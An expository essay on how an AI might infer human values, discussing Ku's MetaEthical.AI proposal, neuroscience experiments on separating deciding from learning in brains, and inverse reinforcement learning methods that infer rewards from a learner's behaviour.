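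The AI therefore looks for a decision algorithm, a description of the brain in terms of beliefs, preferences and rules for choosing. It also needs an implementation function, which translates physical states into the algorithm's terms. Leaving out inputs, the two must satisfy

f(T(b)) = D(f(b))

where b is a brain state, T is the physical process that produces the next state, f is the translation and D is one step of the decision algorithm. Suppose b translates as wanting tea and believing that the kettle is in the kitchen. The algorithm then yields a decision to go to the kitchen. If we instead let the brain run and translate afterwards, we must get the same decision.

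Many algorithms could pass this test. One that translated every brain state as "undecided" would pass perfectly and never make an irrational choice. Ku's summary rules it out by requiring the algorithm to be ambitious, explaining as much of the brain as possible. The algorithm should also compress the brain's physical workings into a much shorter description. Its beliefs should obey the laws of probability, and its choices should serve its preferences. Ku calls this preference for rational interpretations "charity". Without it, the AI could conclude that the tea drinker hates tea and always does the opposite of what they want.

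One early reader doubted that anyone knew how to carry out such steps and asked how many scientific breakthroughs they would take. Ku replied that the only part known to be uncomputable was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and that a finite approximation could replace it. The rest, Ku said, would be computable but extremely slow. Ku had written automated tests for about 42 per cent of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, because code meant for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. The code makes the proposal unusually precise, but that isn't evidence that the proposal computes the right thing.

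### Standards for what to value

The decision algorithm contains two kinds of utility function. A first-order utility function ranks things that might happen in the world, while a higher-order one ranks decisions about what to value or how to decide. The furious father's wish at six o'clock to disinherit his son is a first-order preference. His belief that nobody should rewrite a will in a temper is a higher-order standard.

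Ku defines a brain's *rational utility function* as the one its decision algorithm would arrive at if it made more optimal decisions while avoiding "unrelated distortions of value". These decisions are higher-order ones, so the father decides better when he follows his standards more closely in forming his preferences. A distortion is any change in his values that has some other cause, and Ku expects such causes to include noise, biases and mere associations.

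Ku leaves it to the AI to find out what people's standards are, but suspects that they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's general principles and particular judgements agree after each has corrected the other. On this view, conscious desires matter little unless they meet the standards people implicitly appeal to in reflection. That gives Ku a possible answer to Byrnes's worry about the person who keeps intending to study Swahili. If the intention is just a pleasant idea the person has about themselves, and plays no part in how they reason about what to value, it is not a standard.

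The last step is to express the values in terms of the world. If Anna wants "my sister" to be happy and her sister wants "myself" to be happy, they want the same outcome but describe it differently. The AI works out what each person's concepts refer to, then combines everyone's rational utility functions using a social welfare function, a rule that turns many people's preferences into a single ranking.

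### Weighting possible futures

Ku first planned to extract the higher-order standards from the brain and apply them directly, but by November 2019 had concluded that brains were too messy for that. The revised plan is to simulate every way the person's life and thought might go from now on, and combine the resulting values. Christiano's proposal instead requires someone to choose a single course of experience, E.

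This makes it easier to stray from the original person. Each simulation takes place in particular circumstances, which influence the simulated person in ways that their standards may not endorse. Ku therefore weights each continuation by its *optimality*, *agential identity*, and likelihood. Optimality is how well the continuation's higher-order decisions satisfy the person's standards. Agential identity, which Ku compares to personal identity, is how free the continuation is from unrelated distortion.

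The woman of forty, whom we can call Nora, has many possible continuations, but for simplicity this example uses only two. In one, she thinks through the arguments, talks to parents and to people without children, and decides against having a child. In the other, her father dies, her relatives press her to carry on the family, and she comes to want a child.

| | Changed by argument | Changed by grief and pressure |
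|---|---|---|
| Optimality | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Agential identity | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.243 | 0.040 |
| Share of the pair's weight | 86% | 14% |

The scores are invented. The likelihoods add up to less than 1 because the example leaves out other ways Nora's life could go, so the weight is divided between these two continuations only. Multiplying the scores is also an assumption, because Ku's summary lists the three weights without a formula for combining them, and the code may combine them differently. On likelihood alone, the grieving continuation would have had more than 62 per cent of the weight.

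One good reason to multiply is that it keeps Nora's values from depending on how finely the AI divides her possible future. If the AI divided the grieving continuation into ten slightly different versions, each with a likelihood of 0.05, their products would still add up to 0.040. If it averaged the three scores instead, Nora's reasoned continuation would have 66 per cent of the weight before the division and 24 per cent after it.

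Counting likelihood is odd, though. If Nora lived among people who would never put the relevant arguments to her, the likelihood of the first continuation might be 0.01. Its product would fall to 0.0081, and the grieving continuation would have 83 per cent of the weight. The diner who gave up dish B had a similar problem, because a better-informed preference was possible but improbable. Leaving likelihood out would fix this, but then a year in a padded cell would count as much as an ordinary year unless one of the other two weights were lower for it.

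### Combining the continuations

The AI uses a social welfare function to combine Nora's continuations too, as if they were different people. Ku's first version used only rankings, and a reader of the summary pointed out that rankings don't show which gambles a person would accept. Suppose Nora ranks having a child first, being a devoted aunt second and having neither last. Her ranking doesn't show whether she would give up the certainty of being a devoted aunt for an even chance of having a child or having neither. A demanding course of fertility treatment might present roughly this choice. Ku accepted the point and said the utility functions would have to rank gambles as well as outcomes.

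The same reader noted that the compromise depends on which outcomes the AI treats as the same. A simple points system, which may not be the one Ku uses, shows how much this can matter. Each continuation gives 0 points to its lowest-ranked outcome, 1 to the next, and so on, and the AI multiplies these points by the continuation's share of the weight. If the only outcomes are "child" and "no child", the reasoned continuation, which prefers "no child", wins easily.

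Suppose the AI now distinguishes seven versions of having a child that differ only in the child's name, and both continuations rank the names in the same order. "No child" gets 7 points from the reasoned continuation and none from the grieving one, for a weighted total of about 6.01. The best-named child gets 6 from the reasoned continuation and 7 from the grieving one, for about 6.14, and wins, although nothing about Nora has changed. Letting the continuations rank gambles would help, because they could show how little they care about the name. Ku's initial version takes the list of outcomes as given, from an oracle or from the AI's own model of the world.

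### Bias or taste

Another reader asked how to recognise a distortion, since "One person's bias may be another person's taste." This reader also thought that much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions, so removing them might leave everyone alike.

Ku answered by repeating the definition of a distortion, which is a change in value that the person's higher-order standards did not govern, whatever anyone else thinks of the result. Ku does not believe in norms that apply to all agents, and expects people's standards to overlap without being identical. Even two people with the same standard could end up with different values if that standard required them to take their current state into account.

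That resolves most of the worry about uniqueness. If Nora already loves sad songs, every continuation starts with that love, and she will lose it only if she revises it by her own standards or some distortion removes it. The AI doesn't need to judge whether sad songs deserve to be loved.

The definition is less helpful when a change has mixed causes. Grief over her father's death might start Nora thinking about how short life is, and she might then reason carefully, by her own standards, to the conclusion that she wants a child. One could defend an agential identity score of 0.2 or 0.9 for this change, and the AI's advice to her would depend on which it used.

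The reader also asked whether a higher-order standard could itself be a distortion, and Ku said no. If reflection leads someone to reject a standard, it was still a reason, which other reasons outweighed. But the person can judge it only by their other standards, or by the standard itself if it applies to itself.

### People who want to stop reflecting

After a talk by Ku in 2021, a critic pointed out that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they play. Some of those games reward people for refusing to reconsider anything, so many people may want to freeze their views. The critic asked what the algorithm would do with such people.

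Ku saw no difficulty, because status games are one of the biases the proposal is designed to avoid. The AI would follow the paths on which a person reasons correctly from their fundamental norms. This is a good answer for a man who tells his friends he'll never change his mind about immigration, but who changes it about other things when he sees good evidence. His vow is part of a status game and isn't one of the standards he reasons with.

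Ku's proposal is a poor answer for a believer who sincerely holds that doubt is a sin. Refusing to reconsider is one of his higher-order standards, so a continuation in which he reads the critics and loses his faith would score badly on optimality. He may also hold that one should believe what the evidence supports, in which case the result depends on how strong each standard is in his brain. If he has no such standard, the algorithm will leave his views unchanged. Ku denies that any norm binds everyone and so could accept this, but it means that people whose status games have shaped their standards as well as their opinions will remain under the influence of those games.

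### Simulating the whole person

The same critic asked how the proposal compared with Christiano's, which relies less on a theory of what morality is. Ku replied that Christiano's proposal simulates the whole person, biases included. In Ku's view, nobody would know whether the simulated people were growing wiser, staying stuck in their moral blind spots, going mad in their strange surroundings or slowly turning into someone else. Extra safeguards might help, but Ku considered them patches for bad input and thought it cleaner to identify the process of good moral reasoning and extrapolate only that.

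This describes Ku's original plan better than the revised one. Once Ku gave up extracting the standards directly, MetaEthical.AI also had to simulate messy brains in particular circumstances, and agential identity looks rather like one of the safeguards that Ku dismissed. The proposals still differ, because Christiano's AI accepts whatever the simulated person finally decides, whereas Ku's can give a decision very little weight because of how the person reached it. But to do so, Ku's AI must first have identified the person's standards accurately, and Ku began simulating continuations because that was difficult.

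Ku also offers a safeguard against errors in the theory. The AI could check whether its programmed theory matches what people mean by "ought" and, in an ideal version, correct the theory if it does not.

### Whether the preferences are in the brain

One critic objected to looking for preferences in the brain at all. A thermostat's metal spring bends with the temperature and works a switch. Whether the thermostat's goal is to warm or cool the room depends on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner, which can't be determined by studying the spring. Similarly, if the first human a superintelligence met had an electrode in their head, it might conclude that people value pleasant brain states. If it first met people in their ancestral environment, it might conclude that they value nutritious food or healthy babies, even though their brains are much the same.

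Ku replied that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states. A mind refers to the outside world when its workings make more sense if we interpret it as thinking about the causes of its sensations. If Nora plans for a child who will need feeding whether or not she is in the room, we explain her badly by saying she wants only certain sensations. The reply is plausible, and it gives the AI a way to tell from the brain that most people want real friends, not just the experience of friendship.

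The critic then raised a deeper version of the objection, that preferences belong to our model of a human rather than to the human. A being that knew every particle in Nora's brain could predict which button she would press without attributing any wish to her. The critic asked who the explanation has to be best for, if preferences are whatever best explains a brain. The critic would rather tell such a being to interpret people by their own standards for what counts as a belief or a desire.

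Ku holds that brain states that play the right role really are preferences, just as a whirlpool in a river is real even if someone could track every molecule of water. Ku combines the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation with Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the practice of predicting something by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

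The whirlpool comparison supports Ku on compression, because the length of a brain's description doesn't depend on who needs it. But the algorithm must also be charitable and ambitious, and someone has to decide how much extra length a more charitable description is worth. Suppose the shortest description of the father treats his anger as showing what he wants, while one that is 10 per cent longer treats the anger as interference and makes far more of his choices rational. The father's neurons don't determine which description is better. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a related distinction between Dennett's stance, which is used to predict people, and that of an AI that attributes preferences in order to satisfy them.

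Using people's own ways of understanding one another, as the critic wanted, is not straightforward either. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* also favours an AI that matches its understanding to people's, but admits that nobody yet has a principled way to specify what the AI should match.

### How much of the learning process survives

Ku's proposal includes the part of the learning process that people's standards govern, but most ordinary learning happens regardless of those standards. For example, the bad plate would have lowered the diner's estimate of dish B whatever the diner thought about how to form preferences.

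Whether the AI discounts such an update depends on whether it interprets the estimate as a belief or a preference, which the decision algorithm represents separately. If the estimate is a belief about how B tastes, eating another plate corrects it without changing the diner's values. If the estimate is a dislike, the same plate changes the diner's values by association, and Ku would presumably count the change as a distortion.

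Affection raises the same problem, because few people come to love a friend by applying a standard. A continuation in which Nora grows to love a new friend next year would lose agential identity, unless her standards called for loving people who treat her well.

The date of the scan therefore matters more than it should. Suppose twin sisters have the same brains and the same standards, and neither has ever skated. One has her brain scanned in October. The other skates all winter, comes to love it and has her scan in March. The AI would include skating among the second twin's values because her love of it was already part of the scanned brain. It would discount the same change in the first twin as mere association. The AI also wouldn't apply this filter to the standards themselves. If praise and blame taught Masha as a girl that religious law should decide what she valued, an AI starting from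 a scan at fifteen would have used that standard to judge all her later changes, including her loss of faith.

A defender of Ku could say that most people have a general standard of openness to experience: they want the people they meet and the things they live through to change them. Under that standard, changes that come from friendship and skating would count again, and changes that come from grief might too. If Nora believes that a death in the family ought to change what a person wants, and her other standards agree, her second continuation, the grieving one, might deserve 0.9 for both optimality and agential identity. The two continuations would then differ only in likelihood. The grieving one would have over 62 per cent of their combined weight, so an AI choosing between the two would help her try for a child.

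## Whether deciding and learning can be told apart in a brain

Most of these proposals require separating the part of a brain that chooses from the part that changes how it chooses. Someone has to freeze the learned settings θₜ to find a person's present policy, and isolate the rule L that updates those settings to find the learning process. Ku's AI has to tell which of Nora's changes came from her standards and which came from ordinary learning. Christiano's simulation avoids the problem by running everything forward together.

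### One rule for a lifetime of lunches

The diner who gave up dish B after one bad plate clearly seems to have learned. At the diner's learning rate, any bad plate puts B below A for good, so the fixed rule "order B until a bad plate comes, then order A" predicts every lunch the diner will order. Someone born with that rule would order the same lunches without ever changing how they choose.

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, make this point general. They define an agent as a function λ from histories to actions (strictly, to probabilities of actions), where a history h is everything the agent has done and observed so far. They see no real difference between an agent and a policy of this kind. To describe the agent as learning, one picks a set of simpler policies, called a basis, and a learning rule σ that selects one of them after each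 history:

λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

Here σ(h) is the policy selected after history h, and applying it to h gives the action. For the diner, the basis could contain only "always order A" and "always order B", with σ switching from one to the other after a bad meal. Abel and colleagues prove that every agent has infinitely many bases that could produce its behavior. Any agent can therefore be described either as a learner or as something that follows one fixed rule.

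The definition of the present policy, πₜ(s), freezes the settings, but someone still has to decide which changing quantities are settings and which are part of the situation s. If the diner's estimate of B is a setting, the bad plate changed the policy. If the memory of the plate is part of the situation, the policy did not change, and a diner who has never had a bad plate is already disposed to give up B after one.

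Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that whether a system adapts depends on which changes in its behaviour an observer chooses to count. A thermostat adapts if the observer counts changes in its output as the temperature varies, but not if the observer counts only changes in its response to the same temperature, because that response is always the same. They admit that the argument is philosophical and still lacks a formal proof.

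Some descriptions are still more useful than others. The 2023 paper points out that when an engineer builds a neural network, the obvious basis is the set of policies the network can produce with different connection strengths, and the obvious learning rule is the procedure that adjusts those strengths. Limits on memory and computing narrow the options further. A brain has no designer to consult, but its connections change slowly while its activity changes quickly. One could treat the strengths of its synapses, the junctions between neurons, as its settings, and passing activity as part of the situation.

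Even then, the two categories of deciding and learning may be too few. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a history-dependent agent three components: a way of sorting histories into states, a policy that assigns actions to those states, and a learning rule that selects the policy. Masha's habit of asking "meat or dairy?", which Aronowitz counts among her values, belongs to the first component. The paper keeps that component fixed while the agent learns, but Masha got her way of sorting from her upbringing.

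### What dopamine does

Dopamine is the best evidence that brains separate learning from deciding. The bursts and dips in dopamine neurons' firing resemble the surprise term in the learning formula, a match that de Font-Reaulx credits to Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997). On the standard account, this signal changes the strength of synapses in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, which makes rewarded actions more likely.

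Experimenters can also interfere with the dopamine signal, which gives stronger evidence than resemblance alone. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) discusses an experiment by Stopper and colleagues in which animals chose between two levers. The animals' preference for a lever weakened when the experimenters blocked dopamine activity as the lever delivered food, and strengthened when they triggered dopamine release after the lever failed to deliver. In both cases, changing the dopamine signal moved the animals' later choices away from what the food alone would have taught them.

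The signal also depends on what an animal already knows. In a study by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, also discussed by Wang and colleagues, a monkey looked at targets on the left or right of a screen. Only one side gave juice at any time, and the sides swapped now and then. Once a monkey had discovered that one target had changed, its dopamine neurons responded differently to the other target as soon as that target appeared. The simple update rule can't produce this, because it revises only the estimate of whatever the animal has just tried. The monkey had inferred that the other target had changed too, and this inference affected its teaching signal. So dopamine may be mostly for learning, but it depends on the same sort of knowledge that guides choice.

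### A rat that chooses one thing and learns about another

The brain can compare a value estimate with other estimates to make a choice, or with the reward received to learn from the difference. In most experiments, the animal chooses and learns about the same object, so a neuron that tracks the object's value could serve either purpose.

Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, separated deciding from learning with a two-step task in which rats chose between one pair of ports but learned about another. A rat first poked its nose into one of two choice ports. Each choice port usually opened its own outcome port, but one time in five it opened the other one. The rat then had to enter whichever outcome port was open. One outcome port gave water 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these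 odds switched without warning.

To choose well, it had to combine what it had learned with how the ports were connected. Suppose it values the left outcome port at 0.8 and the right one at 0.2. The choice port that usually leads left is then worth

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

and the other is worth 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The rats' behaviour fitted this kind of planning. After a reward that followed an unusual transition, for example, they tended to switch choice ports, since the other port was more likely to lead back to the same water.

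The researchers recorded 477 units (single neurons or small clusters) in six rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They tested which values each unit tracked, after allowing for the rat's movements, its rewards and the other values.

| Value tracked | Use it would suit | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome port visited | Learning | 170 (36%) |
| Choice port selected | Disputed | 61 (13%) |
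| Difference between choice ports | Choosing | 34 (7%) |

They then used light to silence the region briefly in nine other rats. Silencing it around the time of the outcome reduced the dependence of the next choice on past outcomes that planning requires. Silencing it only between the end of the reward and the next choice had no detectable effect. Four control rats, which received the light but lacked the light-sensitive protein, showed no effect at any time.

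The details of the impairment are more telling. One can rewrite the learning formula as

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × reward

The old estimate summarises earlier rewards. If silencing the region while a reward is arriving damages that estimate, earlier rewards should have less influence on later choices, but the latest reward should have as much as before. Miller and colleagues found this pattern. In their simulations, damage to the choosing step weakened the influence of all past rewards, including the latest.

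This is good evidence that rats use separate signals for choosing and learning in this task. The learning signal still matters to choice, since the rat calculates the value of each choice port from its estimates of the outcome ports. Miller and colleagues also don't identify the mechanism that drives the choice itself, which they place elsewhere in the brain.

The result may not hold for primates. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a long line of work supports the rival theory that orbitofrontal neurons represent the values of options so that the animal can decide between them. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two options one after the other and found that many orbitofrontal neurons encoded the difference in value once the second appeared (*Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*). Miller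 and colleagues found little of that signal in rats. They also acknowledge that in some experiments on mice and primates, disrupting the region on certain trials disrupted the decisions on those trials.

Differences in anatomy between species might explain some of the conflict. *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* places the ability to connect an outcome with the choice that caused it in area 47/12o, which neighbours the orbitofrontal cortex in primates. Monkeys with damage there tend to repeat whatever they were doing when rewards in general were plentiful. Miller and colleagues suggest that the rat's orbitofrontal cortex may do work that primates divide between the two regions. They also suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex might revise an animal's strategy in every species, but at different moments in different tasks. A monkey that revises its strategy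 after seeing two juices and before picking one would seem to be using the region to choose. If so, some of the dispute is about whether last-minute deliberation counts as learning.

### Learning with the connections frozen

If we call synapses the settings, then a system can keep learning after its settings stop changing, as Wang and colleagues show.

Wang and colleagues start from the observation that the brain seems to contain two learning systems. In the slow one, dopamine adjusts synapses. In the fast one, neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead, track recent choices and rewards and use them to update the value of each option through their activity alone. Wang and colleagues propose that the slow system produces the fast one.

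Their demonstration uses a recurrent neural network, in which activity feeds back into the network and can carry information from one moment to the next. At each step, the network receives its last action and the resulting reward as input. The researchers trained it on many problems, each a choice between two levers with different chances of giving a reward, while a dopamine-like signal slowly adjusted the connections. They then froze every connection and gave the network new problems. It tried both levers and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for such problems. Because the connections could not change, the network could only have held what it learned about the new levers in its activity.

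The fast process also behaved differently from the slow one that had built it. The slow rule had a learning rate of 0.00005, while the rates researchers measured in the network's behaviour were thousands of times higher. Those rates rose further when the odds kept shifting, as human volunteers' rates had in an earlier experiment. So a person's learning rate may itself be learned. A diner might have picked up the rate of 0.5 in a town where restaurants kept changing cooks. If cooks had changed less often, the diner might have learned at 0.05, and would have ordered B again after the bad plate.

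In another simulation, networks saw a new pair of pictures every six trials, and one picture in each pair always brought reward. After training, 14 of the 50 networks needed only one trial to learn which picture to choose, as monkeys did in an experiment by Harry Harlow. The published learning curve averages only those 14. So slow learning can produce this kind of fast learning, but not reliably, even in a network.

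The proposal affects two arguments for the view that values are what guides choice now. One was that a woman would still visit her friend on Sunday if a drug had switched off all her learning on Saturday night. But a drug that only stopped her synapses from changing might leave much of her learning intact. If her friend insulted her at the door, she could still become angry over lunch and go home early.

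The other argument, that two people with the same settings and different reward functions would act alike today, may not hold for the simulated network, because its latest reward is an input. Two copies with identical connections and different reward functions could soon make different choices. Wang and colleagues showed something close to this by altering the dopamine-like signal that one version of the network received while its connections stayed frozen. The network's preferences shifted much as those of Stopper's animals had. A defender can treat reward signals as part of the situation and correctly say that both people have the same policy, but nobody could predict what either will choose, even later the same day, without knowing what each finds rewarding.

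### Tests in mice and rats

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested the proposal in mice that licked a left or right spout for water. One spout was more likely to be loaded with water than the other, for example with a 60 per cent chance against 10, and the odds changed every 60 to 80 trials. The slow learning was the mice's improvement over many sessions at following these changes, and the fast learning was their trial-by-trial tracking within each session.

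The researchers used a light-activated inhibitor of CaMKII, an enzyme that synapses need to strengthen. The inhibitor prevents new strengthening but leaves existing connections alone. They switched it on in the orbitofrontal cortex for three seconds after every choice, through 30 sessions. Five mice with the inhibitor improved more slowly than five without it. When the researchers used the inhibitor only after mice had become experts, trial-by-trial learning continued, but silencing the region's activity in experts impaired it.

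Of these experiments, this one comes closest to physically separating changes in how an animal learns from the learning itself. However, the groups were small, and the inhibitor blocked only one form of synaptic change in one region, so changes at other synapses might still have produced the fast learning. Hattori and colleagues also conclude that value signals in this region guide ongoing behaviour, which seems to conflict with Miller and colleagues' finding that these signals contribute little to choice. The two results may be compatible, because Hattori's mice chose between the same two spouts they were learning about, which makes it hard to distinguish a mouse that can't update its value estimates from one that can't use them.

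In an April 2026 preprint, *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues examined what changes when an animal acquires a new way of learning. They trained four rats to look for rewards in a maze with three patches, each with two reward ports. If a rat stayed in a patch, the chance of reward at a port fell by 80 per cent on the next visit, and it recovered only when the rat went elsewhere. At first the rats stayed until the rewards ran out. Later they made brief trips to a poorer patch to let the best one recover, and usually went back even if the poorer patch had just rewarded them.

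The researchers recorded between 70 and 500 neurons at a time in the medial prefrontal cortex. On average, individual neurons encoded value about as strongly late in training as early, but the pattern across the population changed. Early in training, a reward and a missing reward shifted the pattern in opposite directions. Later, both tended to shift it towards leaving the patch, as they should if the rat knows that staying uses up the reward. The recordings come from four animals and don't establish that the new pattern caused the new strategy. But they suggest that the neurons that hold an estimate also take part in updating it, and that experience can change how they do so.

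### What a map of the wiring would leave out

A perfect map of every connection in a person's brain and its strength at one instant would miss anything learned that is held only in brain activity. For example, a copy of Wang's network with the same connections but none of the current activity would have to learn again which lever was better. This may be a minor loss for human values. People still love their children after a general anaesthetic, which profoundly disrupts brain activity, so whatever makes that love last is probably in the structure of the brain.

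Losing the learning rule would be more serious. In slices of brain tissue, Hattori and colleagues stimulated individual dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where many synapses sit. The spines normally grew, but not when the inhibitor was active. Two slices with identical wiring could respond differently to the same stimulation, and a map made beforehand would not show this unless it also recorded the chemistry. Someone who knew how each type of neuron behaves might be able to calculate from the map what the person would do now, but they could not predict from the map alone how a bad meal or a bereavement would change the person.

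A series of maps would help, because a synapse that has strengthened often looks larger. Someone who compared maps from before and after a winter of skating could see where the brain had changed, but would still have to work out the rule behind the changes. The reward function is even harder to infer from a single map, since it depends on which stimuli trigger the reward signal in which bodily states. Ku's proposal avoids these gaps only because it assumes a full causal model of the brain, which contains much more information than a map.

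### Change over years

Masha's loss of faith may have taken years, far longer than the weeks a laboratory animal takes to learn a task. Psychologists mostly rely on questionnaires to study changes that slow. Many use Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values, which includes security, achievement and benevolence. When researchers question the same adults again several years later, they generally find more continuity than change.

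Researchers usually report the correlation between people's earlier and later scores, which measures whether people have kept their positions relative to one another. If everyone in the study became equally more cautious, the correlation would still be perfect. Noise in the questionnaire lowers the correlation, which makes people look more changeable than they are. Suppose the scores correlate at 0.7 over ten years, but at only 0.8 over two weeks. If noise alone keeps the two-week correlation below 1, the correlation between the underlying values ten years apart is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88.

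Stability also doesn't show that learning has stopped. The diner could order A every day for thirty years with the learning rule intact, because A never produces a surprise. One plate of B might change the diner's preference. A questionnaire can't distinguish this diner from one whose tastes have become fixed.

Twin studies instead estimate how far genes explain the differences between people. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so a simple estimate of heritability is twice the gap between their correlations. If identical twins' scores for benevolence correlated at 0.40 and fraternal twins' at 0.25, the estimate would be 2 × 0.15 = 0.30. Twin studies of values generally find some genetic influence, but genes don't explain a large part of the differences between people.

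Heritability is only weak evidence about the innate reward function. If every human were born with the same reward function, it would add nothing to heritability, even if it had shaped everything people care about. Genes could also make one twin pair more benevolent than another by affecting their learning rate, their temperament or the company they keep. A heritability of 0.30 would therefore be compatible with any of the three candidate targets.

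Change over years also bears on the idea that values are the limit of a person's policy, because some learners do better if they never settle. Abel, Precup and colleagues compared two simulated learners in a small grid whose walls and rewards switched at random among ten versions. Over 250 runs, the learner that kept its learning rate at 0.1 earned more than the one that gradually reduced its rate to zero. The diner's estimate of B settled at 1.0 only if the learning rate shrank with each plate, which works well in a kitchen that never changes but badly if the cook might leave. So defining values as a limit may require imagining a steadier world than the one the person lives in.

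### More than one place to draw the line

Behaviour alone never determines how to divide deciding from learning, as the diner's single lifelong rule shows. But experimenters can interfere with one part of a brain and leave another running. Blocking CaMKII slowed learning that takes weeks but spared learning that takes seconds. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex at the right moment weakened a rat's updating but spared its ability to choose based on the latest reward. A division that survives such a test is a fact about the animal, not just a convenient description.

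The brain has several such divisions, at different timescales, and the slow process trains the fast one, so "the learning process" is ambiguous as a target. When a rat late in Sun's experiment has just found water in a poor patch, the simple rule of repeating whatever brought reward favours staying, but the rule the rat has learned from the maze favours going back to the best patch. An AI told to serve the rat's learning process would have to choose between these rules, and de Font-Reaulx's or Butlin's reasons for caring about what teaches the brain don't obviously favour the simpler one. The choice gets harder if brains also have several reward functions.

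"Present policy" also needs a timescale. If the synapses are frozen but neural activity continues, the policy includes everything a person could learn in an afternoon. If the activity is frozen too, it includes only what they would do at that instant. Experiments can show what each version includes, but which one an AI should serve depends on what the AI is for. A robot waiter that relied only on the diner's policy at the moment of ordering would bring a second plate of a dish the diner had just tried and disliked. An AI choosing a school for someone's children should give that person's feelings this afternoon much less weight than the waiter should.

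## What choices and brain data can reveal about each target

An AI waiter and an AI that picks schools might serve different targets, but each has to find out what its target is in a particular person. The present policy is the easiest to observe because every choice is a sample of it, but those samples cover only situations the person has faced. The reward function and the limit never appear directly in behaviour, so an observer has to infer them.

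The main method for inferring goals from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by searching for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. It usually assumes that the person already pursues fixed goals well, apart from random mistakes.

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot that helps someone organise a desk. The robot assumes that the person likes whichever arrangement they use most. If the person is still trying out arrangements to see what works, the robot will learn the wrong preferences.

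Even when its assumption is true, the method can fail to identify a person's reward function. If a person knows two dishes well and always orders A, an observer learns that A is better for them but not by how much. A reward function that scores every dish at zero also fits these choices, since any order is then as good as any other.

### Watching someone learn

When Stuart Russell introduced this problem to AI researchers in 1998, he asked whether an observer could infer the reward function by watching an agent while it learns instead of afterwards. There is good reason to think so. Suppose someone alternates between two unreliable options until it is clear which is better. After n tries of each, the observed average rewards are typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n. To detect a gap of size Δ between the options, the person needs an error smaller than Δ, so n must be roughly proportional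 to 1/Δ². Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of tries. This means an observer who never sees the rewards can estimate the gap from how long the person kept trying the worse option.

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, make this exact for two standard learning algorithms. One of them tries every option in turn and drops an option for good once its average falls too far behind the leader's. In its simplest form, with T choices in total and n tries of each option so far, "too far" means

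2√(2 ln T / n)

When the algorithm drops an option, this margin is close to the true gap. An observer who knows the rule can therefore set Δ ≈ 2√(2 ln T / n), which is the same as n ≈ 8 ln T / Δ². If T is 10,000, a gap of 0.5 takes about 295 tries of the worse option and a gap of 0.25 takes about 1,179. (Ten thousand daily lunches would take 27 years, so few diners are this thorough.)

The observer's error shrinks almost as fast as it would if they could see the rewards, and Guo and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. In simulations, the observer made smaller errors when the learner chose inferior options more often. The errors were larger for very bad options, because the learner soon stopped trying them.

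All this depends on knowing how the person learns. If someone decides in advance to pick dishes at random for a month and then stick with the winner, the trial lasts a month however large the gap between dishes, so an observer learns which dish won but not by how much. An observer who knows the general form of the learning algorithm but not its constants can still compare gaps, for example by finding that one dish is twice as far behind the best as another.

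An observer might wrongly assume that the diner who gave up dish B was an efficient explorer. Seeing the diner eat B once and then A for life, the observer would conclude that B was much worse, even though B is twice as good according to the diner's reward function.

### Learning from each improvement

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Bob, who watches Alice learn a Japanese board game from her grandfather. Bob speaks no Japanese, but he might work out the aim of the game from how Alice's play improves, and eventually beat them both.

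Their method compares a learner's successive policies. It assumes that at each step the learner replaces its old policy π₁ with a new one, π₂, that favours actions in proportion to the exponential of their value:

π₂(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / τ)

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in situation s and then following the *old* policy, including a bonus for keeping choices varied. The number τ sets how random the choices are. Taking logarithms gives

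τ ln π₂(a|s) = Q(s, a) − (a term that depends only on s)

so the observer can read differences in value from how often the learner chooses each action. If τ is 0.3 and the learner picks one action 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, their values differ by 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42. An observer who also knows the old policy, and where each action leads, can subtract the value of the future and recover the immediate reward. The only ambiguity left is that the true reward might include a bonus for entering a situation and a matching charge for leaving it, which makes no difference to the best policy.

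In a small grid world, Jacq and colleagues gave the observer a learner's exact policies before and after one improvement. The learner's score rose from −19.7 to 0.72, while an agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest possible. In tests with simulated robots, the observer had only samples of the learner's movements. On a scale where 0 is the first policy the observer saw and 1 is the last, it outperformed the learner on three tasks, scoring between 1.40 and 1.54. On the fourth, a one-legged hopping robot, it scored −0.99. The researchers suspect that the learner fell so often early in training that the method inferred a reward for lying on the ground.

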